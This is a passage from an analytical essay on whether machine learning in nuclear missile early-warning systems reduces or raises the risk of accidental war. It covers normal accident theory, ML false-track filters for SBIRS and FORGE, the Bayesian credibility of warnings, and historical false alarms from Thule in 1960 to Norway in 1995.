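Each stage of the crisis between North and South had a way out, but *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives a reason to doubt that any of them would work. The book grew out of a study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

Perrow was interested in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little chance for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecture goes wrong, the rest of the timetable carries on. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in such a system, small failures will sometimes combine into a large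 accident however conscientious the staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are very rare.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with a more optimistic theory, which holds that good training, backup systems and learning from mistakes can make dangerous technology extremely safe. Sagan found a series of close calls, although he had expected the evidence to favour the optimistic theory because no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident.

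On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook this for a real attack. The tape was meant to help make the system reliable. During the same crisis, as Johnson notes, the United States went ahead with an ICBM test from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, which a nervous observer could have mistaken for an attack.

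The crisis between North and South goes from loosely to tightly coupled as the time available to make a phone call shrinks from hours to minutes. AI could tighten the coupling in the early stages if one program's output goes straight into another. Shanahan warns that errors could spread through models linked this way. He says no existing simulation can capture how the whole NC3 network would behave in a real crisis.

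Normal accident theory also casts some doubt on the popular remedy of adding a second algorithm to check the first, or another sensor to check both, because this gives a system more parts and more ways for them to interact. Sagan thought that backups sometimes caused trouble for this reason. Backups can still be worth having, as dual phenomenology is, but only if a fault in the backup can't easily spread to the rest of the system.

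The theory is a stronger objection to some uses of AI than to others. A program is fairly loosely coupled if it ranks tracks on one crew's screens and the crew can switch it off. A program whose scores automatically trigger a conference call or change an alert level is much more tightly coupled, even if it is just as accurate.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, and it gives no figure for how often such accidents should happen. Decades without an accidental launch could be due to effective safeguards or to luck.

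### How automation creeps forward

Critics also doubt that AI in warning systems would stay limited. In a hypothetical case, a warning site introduces software to rank tracks by how likely they are to be real. The crew find that they never need the bottom of the list, so the site hides it. The crew now have less to check, so the next shift has fewer people. Later the software starts drafting the launch reports, since the crew were only copying what was on the screen. Eventually it sends any report it scores above 99 per cent, unless somebody objects within ten seconds. Each change is small and somebody is always watching, but the site's commander would probably have rejected the final arrangement if it had been proposed at the start.

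The critics offer a few reasons why each step would lead to the next. Johnson expects competition between rivals to push militaries into using AI before they have tested it properly. He also thinks a crisis could speed this up. If a country discovered that someone had tampered with its warning system, it might automate further and put its nuclear weapons on high alert because it feared for their survival.

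Futurism reports that experts such as Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, also worry that America's commitment to human control could get "eaten away" as Russia and China bring AI into their own command structures. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that, as far as his group could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in NC3. If no written limit exists, small steps towards greater use of AI would not break any rule.

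Lost skills could make reliance on the software hard to reverse. A crew that has relied on it to sort tracks for five years can't simply take the job back when the software fails.

The history of missile warning gives this argument only mixed support. Two operators at Buckley still have to agree on each track after decades of computer processing. Horowitz points out that creep can also reverse, because early accidents often turn an organisation against a new technology. But the 2011 rule lets a site commander in a crisis drop one of the two actions for releasing a theatre missile report, which removes a check when a mistake would matter most.

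Militaries could check for creep at their own sites by recording how many people work each shift, how long they spend on a track and how often they overrule the software. If all three numbers fell while the software's error rate stayed the same, the critics would have a strong case. Outsiders are unlikely to see those figures.

### Would states really be this careless?

Horowitz's objection that such warnings assume careless states applies to the crisis between North and South, in which nobody checks a calendar, explains a precaution or picks up a phone. If each of the five ways out failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail in only one such crisis in 100,000.

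But the reasons are probably related. By the time South prepares its launchers, North's officers have already read a report describing the exercise as possible preparation for an attack. The crew who see the false track know that their commanders have raised the alert. Each mistake affects how the next person sees the situation, so the later checks are weaker than they seem. The true figure could be far higher than one in 100,000, though nobody knows by how much.

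The normal accidents argument applies even when militaries are careful. Horowitz partly concedes this, citing Perrow and Sagan. Countries have built complex systems to ensure that any use of nuclear weapons is deliberate. He accepts that these systems may not make accidents less likely, or may even make them more likely, for reasons other than military inattention.

Part of the critics' case needs no further evidence. A single plausible route from correctly sorted data to a first strike is enough to show that keeping AI out of the launch decision doesn't guarantee safety. Counting a rival's reaction as fresh evidence also has the same mathematical effect whether people or programs do it.

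Neither point shows that adding AI makes a crisis more dangerous. Showing that would require comparing how often analysts misread exercises with and without AI. Horowitz admits that this evidence is lacking, and the gap affects his own reassurances as much as the critics' warnings.

Wargames and workshops can fill only part of the gap. SIPRI's two-day workshop in Stockholm used three scenarios of AI and nuclear escalation, and its participants came from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Such exercises can reveal unforeseen routes to war, but they can't show how likely those routes are. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

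With so little evidence, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Shanahan thinks there may be no better place to apply the precautionary principle, which would put that burden on those who want to add AI. But caution also has risks. Horowitz expects many technologies to go through a "trust gap", when they work better than their users believe. During that period, an officer who distrusted good software might ignore it when it correctly identified an attack warning as false.

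## Does machine learning reduce the false alarms that matter?

How far an officer should trust warning software depends on how often it is wrong, and about what. Machine learning can remove most of the false tracks that crews now reject by hand. In the best public test, on American satellite data, it removed 80 per cent of them. But crews already reject false tracks routinely, without consequence. False attack warnings are far rarer and more dangerous, and they often have causes that filtering tracks cannot fix. When a system gives fewer false warnings, people also have more reason to believe each one that remains.

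### From echo to track

A radar sends out pulses and records the echoes. Its software divides the returning signal into range cells, each covering a short stretch of distance. It then tests whether each cell contains an object or only noise and clutter (unwanted echoes from sources such as rain, waves and hillsides).

One fixed threshold for every cell would work badly, because an echo that stands out over a calm sea would disappear in a storm. The usual solution is to compare each cell with its neighbours. Bauw (2026), in *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles*, sets out the common version, called cell averaging. The software averages the signal in R neighbouring cells and multiplies the result by a factor α to get the threshold:

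α = R × (P^(−1/R) − 1)

P is the chance of a false detection that the designers will accept in an empty cell. In Bauw's example, P is 1 in 1,000 and R is 20, with ten neighbours on each side. The software skips the two nearest cells on each side because a strong echo can spill into them. The factor is then 20 × (1,000^(1/20) − 1), or about 8.25. If the neighbours average 2 units of signal, an echo must exceed 16.5 units to count as a detection. If a storm raises the average to 4 units, the threshold automatically rises to 33.

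Designers who want fewer false detections have to accept more missed ones. Setting P at one in a million raises the factor to about 19.9 and the calm-sea threshold to nearly 40 units, so the software would now miss an echo of 25 units. Every later stage involves the same trade-off. Machine learning can reduce the number of missed detections at a given false-alarm rate, but it can't remove the trade-off.

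Cell averaging can also miss an object when a second one sits in the neighbouring cells, because the second object's echo raises the average. A missile that releases several warheads and decoys could cause this.

Bauw trained a small neural network to take the raw signal and decide whether each cell contained an object, then compared it with the classical method on simulated data crowded with objects. The task was deliberately hard. The network detected 17.6 per cent of the objects and the classical method 14.7 per cent, and the network made about a hundred times fewer false detections. On the faintest echoes, however, the network detected only 7.5 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for the classical method. When Bauw trained the same network on less varied examples, it performed worse overall than the classical method.

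Other researchers keep the classical threshold and improve the data fed into it. *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to sharpen the radar's picture before the software applies the threshold. Many networks are also too large for the computing power of a working radar. *Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) reports an automated search that found a smaller network for airborne radar with the required performance in heavy clutter. None of these results comes from a missile warning radar, so they show what the methods can do but not whether any warning site uses them.

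The next step is to join detections into tracks. Bauw's simulated radar had 1,000 range cells, so a false-detection chance of 1 in 1,000 per cell would produce about one false detection per pulse, even with an empty sky. Tracking software removes nearly all of these. It predicts where an object would be at the next pulse, searches a small window around that point, and starts a track only if detections keep appearing near the predicted positions.

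Suppose the window is three cells wide and the software requires three detections in a row. Noise puts a false detection in the window about 3 times in 1,000, and does so twice in a row about 9 times in a million. At one false detection per pulse, that produces about one false track every 110,000 pulses. Random noise therefore rarely passes the test, and the false alarms that remain come mostly from real sources, such as old rocket bodies, aurora and patches of sunlight moving across cloud tops. A simple rule classifies these as missiles because they persist from one moment to the next and move.

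Learned models can also help with tracking. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts an object's position and weighs that prediction against the new detection. In a variant called KalmanNet, a neural network learns the weighting from examples, which is useful if the object doesn't move as the designers assumed. "Track-before-detect" methods instead add up faint signals along many possible paths before applying a threshold to decide whether anything was there.

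Finally, the software classifies the track by its speed, altitude, acceleration and shape. For example, a missile whose motor has burned out follows a curve that an aircraft doesn't. A radar with fine enough resolution can also record the pattern of strong reflections along an object's length, and neural networks have become good at recognising objects from these patterns. Machine learning has the most to offer at this step, because the differences between a missile and an object that closely resembles one are spread over many measurements and are hard to write down as rules.

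### What the satellites see

Infrared software goes through the same steps but faces a different difficulty. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) models an ICBM's plume as seen from geostationary orbit. With the values it assumes for the plume and the sensor, the signal is about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's noise. The signal from the airframe of a very fast aircraft comes out at only about eight times the noise.

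An ICBM launch is easy to detect unless thick cloud hides it, but the missile's plume is hard to tell apart from all the other bright things on Earth. Civil satellites that look for wildfires have a similar problem. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026), the programs now in use compare each point with its local background, much as cell averaging does, and then apply hand-written rules to throw out sun glint and hot surfaces. The paper's alternative is a neural network that learns from the surrounding picture. It takes up less than a megabyte, so it can run on the satellite itself, and its detection performance is competitive.

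Missile warning software has more to work with than wildfire detection software because a missile moves. A warning centre also can't tolerate some mistakes that a fire service can. But both kinds of software have to deal with sun glint, and the American military has tried to make the same move from written rules to learned ones.

### The false-track filter

Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and there are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures come from *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an announcement by Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment. The false alarms are false tracks, and nobody reports them as attacks.

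In 2022 a proposal to filter out false alarms with machine learning won the command's internal competition, and the project eventually had a budget of $5.4 million. Northrop Grumman, a defence company, developed the software for the SBIRS infrared satellites. The software is trained on archived tracks that people have identified as real or false, and it classifies each new track using dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. The existing processing software stays in place.

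Sources differ on how much the software reduces false tracks. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page gives a reduction of 70 per cent. Reim's Aviation Week article, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gives 80 per cent. Sodders gives the same figure and attributes it to a trial on more than 100,000 tracks in which the software discarded no real events. The two figures may come from different tests, or from different settings of one program.

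An 80 per cent cut in false tracks would leave 240 of them for each real one. If the filter loses no real tracks, the share of tracks that are real would rise fivefold, from 0.08 per cent to 0.4 per cent. A 70 per cent cut would raise it to just under 0.3 per cent. In either case, more than 99 per cent of the remaining tracks would still be false.

At 6,500 events a month, a new one arrives about every seven minutes. An 80 per cent cut would lengthen the interval to about half an hour. The crew could then look at each track properly, which may well do more for safety than the change in percentages.

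However, the figure of 1,200 false tracks for each real one is best treated as rough, because it doesn't fit well with the other published figures. If only one event in 1,201 is real, then 6,500 events a month contain about five real ones. But the squadron commander at Buckley counted about 1,000 missiles in 2020, or more than 80 a month. Perhaps a salvo counts as one event, or perhaps the 6,500 have already been screened. If 80 of the 6,500 were real, there would be only about 80 false tracks for each real one, and an 80 per cent cut in false tracks would raise the real share from a little over 1 per cent to about 6 per cent.

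#### What the test can't rule out

A filter like this gives each track a score, and someone has to choose the score below which a track counts as false. A stricter setting removes more false tracks but raises the risk of losing a real one. The software lost no real tracks in the trial, but how strongly this suggests that it avoids the trade-off depends on how many real tracks there were, and Sodders gives only the combined total.

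If a program misses none of the *n* real tracks in a test, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. If the 100,000 tracks had the everyday mix, about 83 of them were real, and the program might miss as many as one real missile in 28. If the engineers had added real tracks from the archive until there were 3,000, the limit would be one in 1,000. The same sentence in a press release could describe either test, so readers can't tell which limit applies.

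Even the worse figure would hardly matter in a large attack. If 100 familiar missiles were launched at once and the filter missed four, the attack would still be obvious. The filter's mistakes matter more for a single missile, or for an attack made up entirely of a type the software misjudges, because the same error could make it miss every missile.

It also matters whether the software deletes suspected false alarms or only labels them. Sodders describes fewer false events reaching the operators. In an interview with C4ISRNET, John Stengel of Northrop Grumman described software that would label a track as one that "doesn't seem like a real missile" but still show it to a person, who decides. That keeps a misjudged missile in view, but the crew still has to look at every track, which makes a large saving in work hard to achieve.

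### Did it enter service?

Sodders expected the Space Force to accept the filter for operations by the first quarter of 2025, and Reim also reported that it would begin operating that year. There appears to be no public announcement that it did. It may be in use without an announcement, or the Space Force may have dropped it in favour of a much larger replacement.

That replacement is FORGE, short for Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, the new ground system for American missile warning satellites. Breaking Defense's *Firefly to buy SciTec with eye on Golden Dome* (2025) calls it "sprawling, and troubled". Its four parts are a computing framework, the software that processes sensor data, a system for controlling the satellites, and the ground stations. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley accepted the second delivery, which added the data processing.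 According to Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation at the time, the new software is faster and more accurate than its predecessor and better protected against cyberattack.

SciTec (2025), which wrote the processing software, credits "AI/ML throughout the stack" with making the system dramatically more sensitive, so that it detects more and stealthier threats sooner and tracks them for longer. This is the clearest public sign that machine learning has reached American missile warning, but it comes from the seller. Neither Space Operations Command nor Space Systems Command mentions AI in its account of the same delivery, and none of the three gives a rate of false tracks.

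Making sensors more sensitive partly works against reducing false tracks. Stengel told C4ISRNET that as sensors get more sensitive, they produce more false tracks. If better sensors and detection software tripled the number of false tracks per real missile from 1,200 to 3,600, a filter that removed 80 per cent of them would leave 720, which is only 40 per cent below the old figure. The military might reasonably prefer this outcome, in which machine learning helps detect faint missiles that would otherwise be missed but only modestly reduces false tracks.

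The version of FORGE accepted so far supports work on theatre-level events, the less critical side of the mission. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE will be supporting the 2nd Space Warning Squadron by early 2027, and calls that squadron's round-the-clock task a "no-fail mission". FORGE is also due to take in data from the early warning radars, so that operators can match a satellite detection with a radar one. In August 2026 Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced that SciTec, the FORGE developer it now owns, had won a $93.7 million contract to digitise ground-based radars. SciTec's software could therefore be used with both kinds of sensor, which is relevant to whether they would produce the same errors.

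### How believable is a warning of attack?

A false track becomes dangerous only if it helps to produce a false attack warning. How much belief such a warning deserves depends on the system's error rate and also on the base rate, which here means how likely an attack was in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two. If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system reports a real attack, and *f* the chance that it gives a false attack warning on a day without one, then

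chance that the warning is true = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the system would report 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false warning on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. On an ordinary day, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million such days, there would be about one attack and 1,000 false warnings. A warning on an ordinary day therefore has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, and an officer who assumed a computer fault would nearly always be right.

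Suppose that in a severe crisis the daily chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000. Over 10,000 such days there would be ten attacks on average, and the same system would report 9.9 of them and give one false warning. Each warning would then have about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

This is appropriate in the sense that an attack is more likely in a crisis. But false warnings look exactly like true ones, and people who receive a false one during a crisis have good reason to believe it.

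Suppose next that machine learning makes false attack warnings five times rarer, so that they come on one day in 50,000.

| Chance of an attack that day | Credibility with a false warning one day in 10,000 | Credibility with a false warning one day in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 98% |

Every figure goes up. A better filter makes each remaining false warning more believable, because people know that the system seldom gives one.

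That doesn't usually cancel the benefit. In the severe crisis, a leader who would fire on any warning that was at least 90 per cent credible would act on a false warning from either system, but the better system produces a fifth as many. A leader who insisted on 99 per cent wouldn't fire on the warning from either system. But a leader who required 95 per cent would hold back with the old system, whose warning is 91 per cent credible, and fire with the new one, whose warning is 98 per cent credible. For that leader, the improvement turns a false warning that would have done no harm into one that starts a nuclear war. Real leaders don't use exact cut-offs, but some would presumably act on a warning from a system they trusted and not on one from a system they didn't.

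An independent check makes a large difference here. Suppose a satellite warning is 98 per cent credible, but a radar that would pick up 99 per cent of real attacks then detects nothing. The warning's credibility drops to about 33 per cent. So the case for waiting those few minutes is just as strong when the first system is very good.

I have assumed so far that 80 per cent fewer false tracks would mean 80 per cent fewer false attack warnings.

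That assumption is generous, because an infrared track filter would have prevented none of the four American alarms of 1979 and 1980 described earlier. It might have helped with the Soviet alarm of 1983, which most accounts attribute to sunlight reflecting off clouds. If misread sensor data cause a fifth of false attack warnings, removing 80 per cent of those lowers the total by only 16 per cent. The side effect would also be smaller, with the credibility of a warning in the severe crisis rising from 91 to 92 per cent.

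A more serious problem is that engineers measure error rates mostly in calm periods. In a crisis both sides move forces, hold exercises and perhaps jam each other's sensors, and crews expect the worst. Suppose the true chance of a false warning in those conditions is 1 in 1,000 a day. A warning in the severe crisis then has only about a 50 per cent chance of being real, but officers who rely on the peacetime rate of 1 in 50,000 will put the chance at 98 per cent. Horowitz calls the remedy calibration, meaning that people's confidence in a technology should match how well it works, but nobody can calibrate against conditions that have hardly ever occurred.

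### Learning from an attack that never happened

The lack of data on real nuclear attacks hardly affects a track filter, because the filter assesses one track at a time and a missile burns the same way in an attack as in a test. But software meant to recognise an attack as a whole has to be trained on simulations.

A simulated attack relies partly on guesses about physics, such as how bright a plume is and how fast the missile climbs, which engineers can check against recorded launches. It also relies on guesses about the enemy's plan, such as how many missiles would fly, from where, in what order, and what else would be going on. They have nothing to check these guesses against, so a program trained on them learns the plans its designers imagined. It might miss a small or oddly timed attack, or mistake an exercise that resembles an imagined attack for a real one.

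Civil research gives some idea of how simulated data mislead. *Ivan-ISTD* (2025), a study of detecting small infrared objects, identifies artificial noise as a weakness of existing training methods, because noise from real sensors doesn't fit their simplified assumptions. It proposes learning the noise from real recordings instead. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) finds that the field still has no single large, realistic dataset covering the range of real conditions, and that the usual tests don't measure how hard a detection task is. Militaries have better archives than civil researchers, so the lack of realistic data may not affect them. The problem with the tests probably does, because a high score on an archive full of easy cases is little evidence of performance on hard ones.

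Even detectors trained on real data can perform poorly if people have labelled the data wrongly. Radar echoes are especially hard to label because untrained people can't recognise them and experts can disagree about the faint ones. In *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately mislabelled some of the training examples in radar recordings of the sea, then tested the resulting detectors on correctly labelled data. Performance fell markedly with ordinary training as the share of wrong labels grew, but stayed fairly steady with the team's own method until about half the labels were wrong. The benefit was smaller in rougher seas.

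This is reassuring about random mistakes, but less so about consistent ones. The team's proof holds even if hard examples are mislabelled more often than easy ones, as long as no example is more likely to be labelled wrongly than rightly. If crews had regularly dismissed the faint launches of one missile type as glare, the archive would not meet that condition, and a filter trained on it could learn to dismiss those launches too. Its developers would not find the error by testing the filter against the same archive, because the launches would be labelled as glare there as well.

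Engineers could work around some of these problems. They could build artificial raids from recorded launches, so that at least each plume was real, and check old labels against other evidence, such as intelligence about which tests took place. Or, instead of training software to recognise attacks, they could have it report tracks and leave people to judge what the tracks mean. The last option fits the evidence best, because it uses machine learning for tracking, where there are data, rather than for recognising attacks, where there are none.

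### Missiles and sensors the software has not met

Stengel said that when a country modifies a weapon or introduces a new one, developers have to add it to the training so that the system can recognise it. Training requires examples, and the first one may be a launch that matters. Sodders writes that hypersonic weapons, for instance, look dimmer to sensors and that some glide and manoeuvre, so software designed for ballistic paths may lose them or misclassify them.

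The sensors also change. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had provided warning since the 1970s (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). New satellites in several kinds of orbit are to follow. A filter trained on the SBIRS archive has learned how missiles and sun glint appear in SBIRS data. Both will look different on a closer or sharper sensor, and for a while there will be little real data from the new sensors to train on.

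*Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) tested detectors on infrared images from sources they hadn't trained on. Adding a new method to two existing detectors improved the balance of hits and errors by about 6 per cent and prevented more than half of their false detections. Techniques designed for training on a single source didn't help with several, and sometimes made the results worse. For radar, *AWSPNet* (2025) addresses the related danger that a program trained on few examples memorises them instead of learning what they have in common. It uses a method that can work from a few examples of each type.

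Halving the false detections on unfamiliar data is a real gain, but it also shows how many there were to begin with. A warning system could limit the damage from such errors by labelling some objects "unlike anything in training", which would show the crew where to look. Software that can only choose between "missile" and "not a missile" will force a new weapon into one of those two categories.

Both machine learning and fixed rules cope badly with unfamiliar missiles. But an engineer can read a rule and see in advance that it will fail on a gliding weapon, whereas they may not discover that a neural network will fail until it does. The design of the Northrop Grumman software would allow the old rules to keep running beside the new filter. If they do, a track on which the two disagree is worth checking again.

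### When someone wants the software to be wrong

An adversary, unlike sun glint, can adapt when the software improves. Horowitz warns that early warning algorithms might be vulnerable to hacking or spoofing by an enemy or a third party. In general, a deceiver could try to hide a real launch, make the system report a false one, or cause so many errors that operators stop trusting it.

Engineers have long worked on deceptive radar signals. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) surveys the countermeasures, many of which now use neural networks to recognise the deception, so machine learning helps the defender too. But *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) notes that most methods for recognising objects from radar patterns still assume a clean or only slightly disturbed signal, and that jamming mixed in with the echo obscures the features they rely on. The paper proposes a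 network that identifies the object and the jamming together. Such a network still learns from known kinds of jamming, so a deceiver would prefer a kind it has not been trained on.

Rivals have a strong reason not to fake a nuclear attack, since the victim might respond with a real one. A state that means to attack would do better to hide its launch, so a false warning makes more sense for a third party that wants two other countries to fight. An infrared satellite is also hard to fool from outside, because it detects heat and an ICBM produces an enormous amount of it. Someone could get around this by tampering with the data after they leave the sensor, and better plume recognition would not help against that.

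## Would human operators still catch a false alarm?

When tampering, a fault or a mistake corrupts warning data after they leave the sensors, someone has to notice that the warning is false. In every publicly known case, someone has. Officers usually found a second source that contradicted the warning, noticed that the attack looked odd, or had good reason to doubt their equipment. All three become harder if software merges the sources and is nearly always right.

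### The moon, a test program and a faulty chip

The American missile warning radar at Thule, Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later it set off a level five alarm at NORAD, the highest level at the time. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon.

Air Defense Command's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes how officers recognised a false alarm caused by the moon. The radar scanned two fan-shaped zones, one above the other. The moon entered the upper zone 20 minutes after the lower one, and the computers never predicted where anything would land, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the system's stated certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent and notes that some accounts describe a "sense of panic". The official history does not mention panic, but the command that wrote it was also responsible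 for the radar.

After engineers stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, other false alarms soon followed. Vehicles driving near the radar's reflectors caused some, and test equipment caused others. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans until engineers modified the system again in July 1961. All of these problems were simple to fix, but nobody knew about them until the radar was running.

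The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much more convincing. NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted in a report to President Jimmy Carter that the operations staff could not immediately tell that it was spurious (forwarded by White House aide William Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the display had all the signatures of an attempt to destroy American command centres, bombers and missiles.

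Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. Some sensor data reached them without going through NORAD's computers, so they could see that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

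Other accounts make the episode sound more dangerous. According to a document heading published by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an "Attack Was Underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that missile launch crews received a preliminary warning and that at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. This may explain part of the difference. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but his report was secret, and in it he acknowledged that the fighters and the command post had taken off.

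The best-known story about that day is probably the least reliable. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, on a night-time call to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brzezinski heard that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200, and was a minute from ringing the president when a third call cancelled the warning. UPI (2019) also places the alarm at 3 a.m., but Forden says it began shortly before 9 a.m. A night-time call fits the alarm of June 1980 better, so Gates, writing 17 years later, may have merged the two.

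Newspapers blamed the false alarm on a technician who had loaded the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack for testing NORAD's computers had somehow moved onto the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD then built a separate test site for $16 million, and GAO thought this kind of alarm should not recur. In March 1980, while that work was still under way, a similar alarm occurred on a small scale. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* records that during a test at a radar site not yet in service, the system matched a simulated target to a real one. NORAD convened a missile display conference a minute later.

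At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later showed more. SAC rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed ICBMs, and some time later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong because no sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers.

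To end the alarm, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference so that everyone would know there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. Three days later, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

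Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war. GAO thought the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The two judgements are compatible, because Hart and Goldwater were writing about a nuclear launch and GAO about the precautions that come before one. A rival can see those precautions, and journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers who detected the American alert might have started their own. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

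### What Stanislav Petrov doubted

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Its sensor had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Forden explains that Soviet designers had tried to prevent this by pointing their satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that may not have happened since the system entered service the year before.

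Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had several reasons to doubt the warning. His training had taught him to expect an all-out strike, and he later said that people don't start a war "with only five missiles". WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) adds that the system was fairly new and he didn't completely trust it. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, according to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. Akarinohon's *Stanislav Petrov*, a weaker source, adds that the warning had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast.

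The lack of any radar detection was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because ground radar could detect missiles only well after launch. Petrov was also far from certain. In an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said that he had no time to think about starting a world war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He told the BBC that he had felt unable to move, as if sitting on a hot frying pan.

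How close this came to war depends on what Petrov's superiors would have done. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. Forden suggests that the Soviet command might not have wanted to start a war based on a warning from one new system, but also that it might have launched if the glint had looked like hundreds of missiles. Petrov's decision removed a serious danger, but other people would still have had to decide to fire.

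Two of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm would be weaker with a better system. After ten years of accurate warnings, the equipment would no longer be new or suspect, and an alert passing 30 checks quickly would be normal for modern software. The small number of missiles would still look odd, but only because this particular error happened to produce five.

### A real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles, heading away from Russia. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile that an American submarine might fire to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the device for consulting his military advisers.

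Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack, but he also gives a good reason to think the danger was smaller. Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields around the clock, so he infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no mass attack was under way. Nobody has published what was on the screen.

The radar correctly detected a large rocket rising. The scientists' side had sent notice of the launch beforehand, which would have explained the rocket, but that information was not in the radar data.

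### Would a learned filter have prevented these alarms?

| Alarm | Where the error arose | Would a learned filter have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | In the sensor data, which contained real echoes from the moon | Probably not at first, because nobody had recordings of moonrise to train it on. Later, a simple fix was enough. |
| NORAD, 1979 | In the input data, when a simulation reached the live display | No. The data imitated a valid attack. |
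| NORAD, 1980 | In communications equipment, after the analysis was complete | No. The filter would have done its work before the faulty chip altered the message. |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | In the sensor data, which contained reflected sunlight | Possibly, if its training data had included that rare alignment. |
| Russia, 1995 | In the interpretation of a real rocket | Probably not. It would have been right to report a rocket, and this was the largest research rocket ever launched from there. |

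A filter might therefore have prevented one of the five alarms, or two if it had been trained on radar echoes from the moon. More worryingly, AI elsewhere in the system might have hidden the clues that officers used. In 1979, officers checked NORAD's display against the sensors, which they could not have done if they had received only a combined assessment. In 1980, the numbers kept changing and differed from place to place. Software that combined them into a single estimate would have made the fault look more like an attack.

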